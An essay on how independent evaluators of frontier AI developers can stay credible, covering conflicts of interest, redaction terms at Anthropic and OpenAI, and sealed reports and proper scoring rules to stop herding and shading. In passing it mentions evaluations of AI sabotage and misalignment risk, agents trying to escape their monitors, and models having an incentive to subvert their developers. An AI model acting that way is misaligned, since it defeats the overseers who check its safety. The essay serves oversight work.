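Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't address the developer's power over evaluators' future access. No policy can remove this conflict of interest, because everyone who evaluates the developer has it.

The open letter's protection against retaliation would cover hostile lawsuits and loss of funding. But a developer that doesn't want an evaluator back can let the agreement expire and blame a change of priorities. Fixed terms that neither side can cut short would help more. At a minimum, evaluators should state when their access ends and who decides on renewal.

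### Would strict rules leave enough evaluators?

Bak-Coleman says the second essay came about because people involved in the Forum got in touch after the first and recommended AEF-1. It appeared on December 3, and the Forum doesn't seem to have answered it publicly yet. The open letter did concede in September that far more work was needed to make embedded evaluation effective.

People usually defend loose rules by saying there are too few experts. METR has only about 35 employees, according to Gyges. If it excluded everyone with a former employer, friend or partner in the industry, it might have nobody left who could do the work.

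The running example roughly shows when a conflicted expert is worth using. In that example, an honest report from tests as precise as the prior reduces readers' expected squared error from 1 to 0.5. An honest report from an expert whose tests are three times as precise would reduce it to 0.25, but shading every score by half a point adds 0.25, bringing the error back to 0.5. Readers who take reports at face value should then have no preference between the biased expert and the honest but less skilled evaluator.

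If the best available replacement has tests a third as precise as the prior, the replacement's error is 0.75, and readers are better off with the biased expert. But if the expert shades the report by a full point, the expert's error rises to 1.25, and readers would do better with no report. The comparison also becomes less favorable to the expert as reports accumulate, because random errors tend to cancel out but a consistent bias doesn't.

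The shortage of experts is a good reason not to ban everyone who has worked in the industry. But it doesn't justify letting someone in job talks help write the verdict, because recusing one person for a few months is a small loss. It also doesn't justify leaving past jobs off the checklist, since disclosing them doesn't exclude anyone.

The EU may adopt a graded approach. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop at which the EU's AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A score could let an expert with a slight conflict take part while warning readers about it. How well this works will depend largely on whether a high score for expertise can offset a low one for independence.

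Experts from 19 organisations attended, and the organisers had chosen them partly for their experience of evaluating models. So the AI Office will probably score some organisations that helped to shape the scoring, including by suggesting changes to the criteria for financial independence.

### Does disclosure work?

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers got a closer look and sent them suggestions. The researchers paid some advisers for helping the estimator be accurate and others more if the estimator guessed high.

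Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and those rewarded for high guesses suggested about $20. When advisers knew that the researchers had told estimators about the incentive for high guesses, the average suggestion rose to about $24. Estimators adjusted for the bias, but not nearly enough. Disclosure made their guesses less accurate and lowered their earnings, while the advisers earned more.

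Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount their advice, much as an evaluator who wants to look skilled slants a report further once readers learn to correct for the slant. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Unlike these advisers, AI evaluators have reputations to protect and will publish again, and many of them care about the subject. The advisers also couldn't get rid of their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept one. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to refuse it, apparently because they wanted to be able to say they had none.

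Evaluators should therefore publish their ties before an evaluation starts, rather than in the finished report, so that they can still replace anyone with a conflict.

Expert readers may not make much use of disclosures either. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial at a medical journal. Across about 3,000 reviews, reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures rated the papers' quality about the same as reviewers who didn't. Perhaps the reviewers thought the conflicts were harmless, or perhaps they didn't know how much to mark a paper down. Someone who learns that 32% of Transluce's revenue came from Anthropic employees likewise has no formula for turning that percentage into a correction to a risk score.

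Disclosures are more useful to someone checking a whole record. An auditor who knows which staff had ties to a developer can compare their sealed scores with those of colleagues who had none, and estimate how much the ties affected the scores.

### A checklist

These rules are based on AEF-1 and the open letter. Where those leave gaps, the rules draw on auditing and medicine. In these rules, "developer" includes the developer's direct competitors.

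| Kind of tie | Bar | Recuse the person | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Working for a developer while evaluating | Job talks or an open offer; past work on the model or safeguards under review | Any other work for a developer in the past four years |
| Shares | Developer equity held by the evaluating organisation | Developer shares held by staff, their partners or dependants | Developer shares that staff sold in the past four years |
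| Family and friends | | A partner, parent, sibling, child or close friend whose work is under review | The number of recusals, without private details |
| Funding and control | Control by a developer; pay that depends on findings; other significant business with a developer | | Small stakes held by developers; donors with large holdings in developers; free use of models |
| Future access | Ending access because of a finding | | When access ends and who decides on renewal |

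## Set the terms of access and publication

Even an evaluator with sound funding and no conflicts of interest can mislead readers if developers decide which of its reports are published. Suppose evaluators complete 100 assessments and 20 are unfavorable. If developers block half of the unfavorable ones, readers see 90 reports, and the share that is unfavorable appears to be about 11% instead of 20%.

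### What readers can infer from a missing report

The simplest remedy is to announce each blocked report. Readers would then see 80 favorable reports, 10 unfavorable ones and 10 notices that a developer had stopped publication. If they assume that developers block only bad news, they will conclude that 20% of the reports were unfavorable, so blocking a report gains the developer very little.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that suspicion of this kind can force sellers to reveal even mediocre news. Suppose, for example, that every AI model gets a risk score from 1 (safest) to 5, with each score equally likely, and its developer can publish or hide the score but can't change it.

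1. If nobody published, readers would assume the average, 3. Developers with a 1 or a 2 look better if they publish.
2. Readers then know that a missing score is a 3, 4 or 5, and assume 4. Developers with a 3 now publish too.
3. A missing score must be a 4 or a 5, so readers assume 4.5, and developers with a 4 publish.
4. Only the 5s are left, and readers treat every missing score as a 5.

All this depends on readers knowing that a score exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) analyzes what happens when they don't. Suppose evaluators test only half of all models, and readers can't tell which half. Developers with a 1, 2 or 3 publish their scores. Those with a 4 or 5 don't, so readers can't distinguish their models from the untested ones, which average 3. Readers therefore estimate that every model without a published score is about a 3.4, and a developer with a 5 looks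 only slightly worse than average. If evaluators tested nine models in ten, that estimate would rise to about 4.3, and only developers with a 5 would withhold their scores.

Readers need to know about an evaluation before anyone knows the result. Announcing evaluations in advance would achieve this and would also expose shopping for evaluators. The silent exit in METR's Frontier Risk Report had the opposite effect.

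Grossman and Milgrom wrote about sellers and Dye about company managers, and real readers are probably less suspicious than the ones in these models. Developers also have innocent reasons for secrecy. Suppose they block ten favorable reports as well, to protect trade secrets. Readers now see 20 notices, half of them for unfavorable reports, and can't tell which half. If they know how often secrecy is innocent, they can still work out what share of the blocked reports are unfavorable, but each developer that blocked an unfavorable report looks only 50% likely to have done so.

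A rule that withholds reports regardless of their findings does less damage. If developers withheld half of 100 reports at random, readers would see about 10 unfavorable reports among the remaining 50, which matches the true rate of 20%. They would have less evidence, but it wouldn't be biased.

### METR's reports on Anthropic

Developers have reviewed evaluators' drafts for years. Lucas Sato of METR listed the material cut from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said the cuts had not changed the report's conclusions or tone, and thought this kind of review was reasonable for a report that METR never meant as formal oversight.

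The terms of METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's section on misalignment were more restrictive, because Anthropic could veto the review as well as redact it. Anthropic used neither power, but a veto would also have blocked METR's disclosure statement. Readers see such statements only in published reviews, so "the developer didn't use its veto" will be true of every review they read. An evaluator that accepts a veto needs a separate right to announce its use.

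The stakes here were lower than the word "veto" suggests. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published in November, went much deeper. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

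METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. With a range that wide, readers would want to see why METR settled on two, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

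Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. It also disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, and they would not have known this under the older terms.

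Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is believable, since a study of what speeds up a company's research comes close to instructions for doing the same elsewhere, but outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the report alarming and regretted the redactions that affected its finding that nothing obvious would stop the acceleration. Readers who doubt that finding cannot test it.

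The access did let METR correct an impression Anthropic had given the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

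Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, and few outsiders would have thought to question it. METR could question it because it had read the private version and had permission to publish how the two differed. An evaluator whose contract gave it access without that permission would know that the public had the wrong idea but be unable to say so.

Evaluators with private access can also judge a developer's redactions. METR (2025) saw Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and concluded that the cuts in the public version were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. Developers can have innocent reasons for secrecy, so it helps if someone who has read the missing passages can tell readers whether they concealed bad news. But an evaluator that depends on the developer for access isn't ideal for this role.

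Neither of METR's autumn reports is a fair test of what Amodei promised in September. The research assessment began in August. The misalignment reviewers started before Anthropic's October post on independent evaluators, didn't have the access to information that the post describes, and expect different terms in future. Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control, which could protect them a lot or fairly little, depending on what Anthropic can still remove. METR chose its own words in November but still couldn't publish most of its best evidence. An evaluator that signs up under the pledge should ask for a written limit on what Anthropic can remove.

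### OpenAI's four pilots

On September 22, OpenAI set out principles that would give developers time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them, and let developers request redactions (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November it announced pilots with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, under common protocols on scope, on-site work, disputes, conversations with staff, cooling-off periods and publication.

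Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Any further access needs OpenAI's approval. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Every embedded evaluator should adopt this practice, which applies the remedy for blocked reports to refused access.

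If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so it could notice if OpenAI cut something merely because it was embarrassing. A published sentence from the committee on whether the public version gives a fair picture would be useful, even though outsiders may not regard a committee of OpenAI's own foundation as neutral.

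The biggest restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Because the ban applies whatever the results are, it shouldn't bias the published findings in either direction. But it excludes the models the public knows least about. OpenAI could lift the ban for each model on the day it is released, or after a fixed number of months if it is never released.

Apollo's terms depend more on OpenAI's motives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Almost everything inside a developer is confidential, so a developer that dislikes a finding can usually give another reason for objecting to it. Apollo is protected mainly by its right to explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls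 this kind of right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer says that a team has been ignoring alerts from the software that monitors agents. The engineer might be wrong, so the rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding. It also means that OpenAI hears about the complaint first. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers will learn much more if Apollo can also say what the complaint was about.

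Employees may be reluctant to talk to evaluators. OpenAI approves a list of staff whom Apollo can speak to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. This presumably discourages employees from sharing awkward information.

| Arrangement | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Any part of the review, or all of it | Whether Anthropic made cuts, provided the review appears |
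| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | All results on internal-only models; other non-public information on request | Refused access; whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information on request, but not just for being unfavorable; staff statements nobody has confirmed | Its working conditions, refused attestations and the effect of redactions |

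The other two pilots differ in how much choice the evaluator has over what to examine. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Choosing the largest run doesn't look like an attempt to steer METR toward one with few problems. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so outsiders will probably learn least from its work.

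### The critics and the developers' reasons

Altman promised employee-like access, but by most accounts the pilots fall well short of it. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed really free to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal Slack, where staff message each other. Von Arx said employees matter because they point out what evaluators are missing.

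OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides could be right, since an evaluator can have deep access to a few systems and still not know which other ones to ask about.

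Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilots, because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but should also be clear that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the pilots fulfil its commitments under a White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds it telling that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge. The pilots may still be a step towards fulfilling the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, based on broader access, though they haven't settled the details.

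Developers have good reason to be careful, because anyone who stole an evaluator's files could get several companies' secrets at once. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents on its systems this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed its infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR found no sign that the attackers got anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

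This argument supports controlling where evaluators work more than it supports limiting what they can see. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices, so a thief who broke into Transluce's own network should find much less. With that arrangement in place, it's hard to see how a list of approved employees makes a leak less likely.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason for redaction. Protecting them can also improve safety, because a method that speeds up AI research could help a careless rival. But a trade secret only justifies cutting a particular figure or technique, and the evaluator can usually still report which way the evidence pointed. If the developer wants to cut that too, it should explain why in writing to someone who can overrule it.

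### How long a developer can hold a report back

Developers also ask for time between receiving a report and its publication. This is sensible for some findings. If an evaluator discovers a way to get past a model's safeguards on biological weapons, the developer should have time to block it before the evaluator publishes it.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it's undesirable, malicious actors could soon do real harm with it, and the developer could feasibly make a specific fix. Transluce warns the developer about these vulnerabilities first, as is customary in cybersecurity. It classifies most of the problems it finds with how models behave as behavioral flaws instead. A model's tendency to deceive its users would usually be one of these, since there is no patch to wait for.

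Unequal delays can bias the published record even if every report eventually comes out. Suppose evaluators finish 100 reports at a steady rate over 100 days, and 20, spread evenly over that time, are unfavorable. Favorable reports are published at once, while unfavorable ones wait 30 days so that the developer can respond. On day 100, readers have seen all 80 favorable reports but only 14 unfavorable ones, so about 15% of the published reports are unfavorable. If every report waited 30 days, readers would have fewer reports but would see the correct rate of 20%.

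The delay before publication should therefore be the same for good and bad news, and end on a date that the developer can't move. If a real vulnerability needs a longer delay, the evaluator can publish the rest of the report on time and state that it is holding something back. The evaluator should also describe each problem as it was when found, even if the developer has since fixed it. Otherwise a developer that is bad at finding its own faults but quick to fix the ones others find will look as if it never had any.

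### Vouching for evidence that readers can't see

Some evidence about a developer will always be secret, so an evaluator has to choose between using it and relying only on public evidence. A Redwood Research researcher who posts on LessWrong as Buck calls the use of secret material "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. The evaluator reads private material and passes on only a conclusion that readers can't reconstruct.

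Readers need to trust an evaluator more when it reports a conclusion based on confidential facts than when it reports a plain fact from inside a company. If METR writes that it interviewed 15 employees, readers need only believe that METR isn't lying. If it writes that things look fine on the basis of facts it can't share, readers also have to believe that it interpreted those facts well, without being swayed by its own interests or anything else that leads evaluators to shade their reports.

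Private evidence can still be worth using despite the risk that the evaluator will shade the report, just as an expert with a conflict of interest can still be worth consulting. If the private evidence is three times as precise as the prior and the public evidence is only a third as precise as the prior, a report based on the private evidence is the better guide unless the evaluator shades it by more than about 0.7 of a point. The public evidence may be even weaker on questions such as whether a company's agents have tried to escape their monitors.

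If an evaluator uses only public evidence, the developer has no access to withdraw. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The three that METR produced without any company involvement all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can test a released model without the developer's help, but it can't find out from outside how a company uses its unreleased models.

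Evaluators also know things they never put in a report. METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Developers would be unlikely to give METR access without rules like these. But the rules would also keep METR silent if its staff were worried, so its silence about a company shouldn't reassure anyone.

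### Whether to mark a developer down for refusing access

If a developer denies an evaluator access, the evaluator can give its best guess or assume the worst. Buck explains why neither is satisfactory. If evaluators give their best guess, any developer that is doing surprisingly badly is better off refusing access. If they assume the worst, outsiders can't take their scores at face value, and the developer can tell its staff that the evaluators don't know what goes on inside the company.

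Something like this happened to AI Lab Watch, a site that rated AI companies on safety using public evidence. It initially gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little about its security. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the site less credible or less useful. They may have known that Google's security was good, but the site's readers couldn't have known.

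A best guess should include some penalty for silence. In Dye's example, an average untested model would score 3, but readers sensibly put a model at 3.4 if its developer is silent, because silence is mild evidence of a bad result. Raising the score from 3.4 to 5 goes beyond the evidence to punish the developer. This might well get more developers to disclose their results, but it is exaggeration as the term is used here, even though it serves the public and not the evaluator.

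The evaluator can publish its best estimate of the risk, with a wider range when it has seen less. It can also publish a separate grade for access, based on what it asked for and what the developer refused. A regulator or customer who wants to punish secrecy can then use the access grade, without anyone having to distort the risk estimate.

### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Cotra (2026) offers the most ambitious answer to secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that evaluators should produce much more evidence about whether AI systems might escape human control, as scientists would, and publish as much of it as they can. Cotra has worked under these restrictions and draws on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, but writes in a personal capacity. The paper argues that it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" companies' safety claims, because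 there are no settled ways to measure this risk and what companies say about it is mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

Cotra expects this to help in several ways. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could join the debate. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators are good, making it harder for a company to rely on a friendly one. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they would no longer have to trust its judgment.

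OpenAI's September principles partly address the complaint about vagueness. They define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and call for its assumptions and limits to be stated. One of the claims Apollo will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. That claim is specific enough to investigate, though people could still argue at length about whether the evidence had refuted it.

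The Hugging Face report gives an idea of how much an evaluator can disclose. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks that anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret it about as well as its authors can. That seems slightly generous, because another team would need the prompts to repeat the analysis exactly. Readers can still judge it far better than the November assessment, for which only the authors had seen most of the best evidence.

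Subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Companies gain little by hiding how they catch misbehaving agents, and everyone is safer if their rivals learn from it. The evidence on faster research is what a rival would most like to copy, so Cotra's hope that companies will learn from each other conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting it. Evaluators can expect to publish more about safeguards than about capabilities, so readers should be more careful with verdicts about capabilities.

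An evaluator that publishes its evidence can still slant its report, for example by releasing 50 accurate transcripts and leaving out the five that mattered. Few lawmakers will read any of the transcripts, but they will read the verdict, so the evaluator still has to write one and show which evidence supports it.

The evaluator and the developer could do much of their bargaining over evidence before the work starts. They could list the measurements that the report will include whatever the results, and those that are too sensitive to publish. The developer could raise concerns about trade secrets then, while neither side knows which results will be embarrassing.

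## Use several evaluators and score what they predict

Suppose three evaluators test the same AI model, and each has a 70% chance of being right about whether it is dangerous. If their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 78% of the time, because all three are right in 34% of cases and exactly two are right in another 44%. If the second and third evaluators copy the first, the majority verdict is right only 70% of the time, and readers learn no more from three evaluations than from one.

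### Don't let evaluators report in turn

Statistical herding can spread down a line of evaluators. Suppose nine of these evaluators report one after another, and the public starts out evenly split. Each gives the verdict it thinks more likely, and follows its own tests if the evidence is balanced. If the first two say "safe" and the third gets a bad test result, the third has two good results against one bad one, so it also says "safe". It would have said "safe" whatever its tests showed, so its verdict adds no information, and every later evaluator is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

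When nine evaluators report in turn, the majority is right 84% of the time, compared with 90% when they report independently. Readers' overconfidence may do more harm than this loss of accuracy. Readers who assume that nine matching verdicts are independent would expect them to be right 99.95% of the time. If a cascade started after the first two verdicts, all nine reflect only two evaluators' evidence and are right 84% of the time.

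Sealed, simultaneous reports prevent this:

1. Someone other than the developer writes the questions and sends the same ones to every evaluator.
2. Each evaluator gives a third party its verdict, its probability and its main evidence by a deadline, without having seen anyone else's.
3. The third party releases all the reports at once.
4. The evaluators discuss their differences and may publish revised verdicts next to the originals.

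Discussion among the evaluators is useful because one may have spotted a mistake that the others made. Keeping their original reports lets readers see who agreed before the discussion and who changed their mind afterwards.

Sealing doesn't help with mistakes that all the evaluators make for the same reason. If their tests all miss the truth in the same 15% of cases, the majority can't be right more than 85% of the time, however many evaluators there are. So the evaluators need different methods as well as different staff.

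Readers should also see the dissents. If three independent evaluators all say "safe", and the public was evenly split beforehand, there is a 7% chance that the model is dangerous. If one dissents, the chance is 30%. A joint statement that the evaluators had found the model safe would be accurate in both cases. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to let evaluators say how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the developer's staff.

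Readers also can't interpret matching numerical scores without knowing how the evaluators arrived at them. In the running example, three evaluators who each get an independent signal of 2 will each publish an honest score of 1. The average is 1, but the best estimate from all three signals is 1.5, because each evaluator discounted its signal without knowing that two others had got the same one. If two of them had copied the first, the best estimate would be 1. Averaging independent probability forecasts understates the combined evidence in the same way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) notes that methods that move the average forecast closer to 0 or 1 consistently beat simple averaging in practice.

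Evaluators at the same developer don't always answer the same question independently. For example, the assignments of OpenAI's four embedded assessors overlap only partly. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face hack together, which pooled their expertise but didn't give readers two independent conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends involving several organisations where necessary, mainly so that the evaluators together have all the skills they need.

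Duplicating whole assessments would take a lot of time from the few people qualified to do them. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood had only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. It would take less work for each evaluator to keep its own speciality and submit sealed answers to a short list of questions shared by all of them.

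### Named or anonymous judgments

Publishing names next to each verdict might make evaluators work harder, or make them more afraid to disagree. The US central bank provides some evidence of both. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff prepare the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 Alan Greenspan, the chairman, revealed that staff had kept transcripts all along. The bank soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

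*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare what 19 committee members said before and after they knew the public would read it. Afterwards, in the policy debate, members spoke about 30% more words and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They seem to have been reading out prepared remarks. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

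The economy was also shifting over those years, so Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans, who had less need to prove themselves. Each meeting began with a discussion of the economy, for which members had prepared. After the change, newcomers used more numbers in this discussion than veterans and covered more topics. In the policy debate that followed, newcomers asked fewer questions, covered fewer topics and became less likely to dissent from Greenspan.

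Hansen and colleagues concluded that the extra preparation probably mattered more than the conformity, because the topics newcomers raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, including Greenspan, would talk about later. But newcomers could influence the agenda without being right. The evidence on preparation is also a little weaker than it looks. When the researchers reran their analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the first discussion rose by a similar amount, though chance could explain that rise. The evidence on dissent is weaker too, because it relies on a predicted probability of dissent. With an earlier study's direct record of who dissented, the difference between newcomers and veterans wasn't significant.

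Formal votes changed more sharply. Calomiris (2020) reports that the bank's governors, who work together in Washington, cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those came after 1993. The presidents of the regional reserve banks cast the other 72 dissents in that later period. Publication can't be the whole explanation, because it applied to both groups. Calomiris thinks members now negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. People may find it easier to keep dissenting when they belong to a separate organisation with its own staff, which would favour using several evaluators over one large team.

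The study suggests naming evaluators in the sealed reports, which each prepares alone, and keeping their later discussion private. Naming the organisations is enough. Individual staff can be identified only by their permanent codes, which still allow a long record to be checked for shading.

### Pay evaluators for accurate probabilities

Sealing reports stops evaluators from copying each other, but each can still shade its report towards the prior or the developer's wishes. Scoring their predictions with a proper scoring rule discourages this, because an evaluator gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Meteorologists developed the first such rules in the 1950s. Brier's 1950 rule, still among the most widely used, gives a loss of (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

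Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that outsiders will break a model's safeguards within a month. If it says 30%, its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it says 10%, its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. For any belief p, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The evaluator can't change the first part. The second part is the penalty for shading, here 0.2² = 0.04, and it is the only part of the score that gives the evaluator a reason to be truthful. Small departures add almost no penalty. Saying 25% instead of 30% adds 0.0025, a sixteenth of the penalty for saying 10%.

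The money at stake therefore matters a lot. Suppose a funder deducts $100,000 times the Brier loss from the evaluator's fee. Saying 10% instead of 30% costs the evaluator $4,000 on average. If the lower figure earns $5,000 worth of goodwill from the developer, shading pays. If goodwill grows steadily as the reported risk falls, the evaluator does best with

r = p − B/(2M)

where M is the stake and B is the value of the goodwill per unit of probability, $25,000 in this case. The evaluator reports 17.5%. Raising the stake to $1 million brings the report up to about 29%, but no finite stake brings it all the way to 30%. Scoring works best once other reforms have already made the developer's goodwill less valuable.

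Calibration alone is too easy a test for a funder to rely on. An evaluator is well calibrated if events it calls 10% likely happen 10% of the time. If one model in ten is dangerous, an evaluator that says "10%" about every model will be perfectly calibrated without running a test, and its average Brier loss will be 0.09. Another evaluator might rate a fifth of the models 40% likely to be dangerous and the rest 2.5%. If it is right about those rates, it is equally well calibrated, but its average loss is lower, at about 0.07. Marinovic and colleagues describe a proof by Foster and Vohra (1998) that a forecaster that knows nothing can look almost perfectly calibrated by randomising its forecasts in a suitably complicated way.

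### A prize for the best score

Many forecasting competitions give a prize to whoever has the best score. The scoring rule then no longer works as intended, because forecasters care about beating their rivals rather than the size of their own loss.

In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely and a rival thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks is 20% likely. If it reports 95% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, so it raises its estimated chance of winning to 80%. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically push their probabilities towards 0 or 1. Evaluators competing for attention exaggerate their risk scores for much the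 same reason.

Real competitors do this. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs one each year on an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he modelled both the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no rule for picking a single winner can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest unless it involves some luck. They proposed a lottery, which they call ELF. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning the prize is

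1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier loss. The idea comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who proposed paying each forecaster according to how far it beat the others' average. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so the only way to improve its chances is to improve its own expected score, and honesty does that best.

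In the example, suppose the rival says 90%. The first forecaster can expect to win the lottery 50.5% of the time if it honestly says 80%, but 49.4% of the time if it says 95%.

Those figures also show that the lottery's winner is close to random and that a forecaster loses little by exaggerating. Witkowski and colleagues showed that, with two forecasters and one event, and under mild conditions, no rule that makes honesty the best strategy picks the better forecaster more often than the lottery does. Their second method, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If one of two evaluators has a 55% chance of winning each lottery, which requires a large advantage in accuracy, it wins the prize 62% of the time after ten events and about 84% of the time after 100. I-ELF also assumes that forecasters believe the events are independent,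 which isn't true when the events are several claims about the same AI model.

AI evaluators probably don't need a lottery. Competition organisers like a single prize because it attracts publicity and saves them from making hundreds of small payments, but a funder with only a handful of evaluators can pay each one according to its own score. The funder shouldn't be the developer, and the rules would need careful wording, because the open letter forbids any reward that depends on an evaluator's findings and a Brier payment depends on both the findings and what happens next.

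Neither method stops journalists from publishing a league table. If donors follow the table, the evaluators will compete for first place again, however the funder pays them. Publishing whether each evaluator beat a fixed benchmark, such as always stating the historical rate, would be safer because any number of evaluators can beat it at once. The pollution auditors in Gujarat competed for bonuses, but half of them got the top rate, so they had less reason to gamble on being first.

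### Rare events

Scores are weak evidence of how well an evaluator predicts rare events until many predictions have been scored. Suppose each of 20 unrelated dangers has a 5% chance of occurring. One evaluator correctly estimates 5% for each, and another estimates 1%. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 occurs, in which case the evaluator that understated the risk gets the better score.

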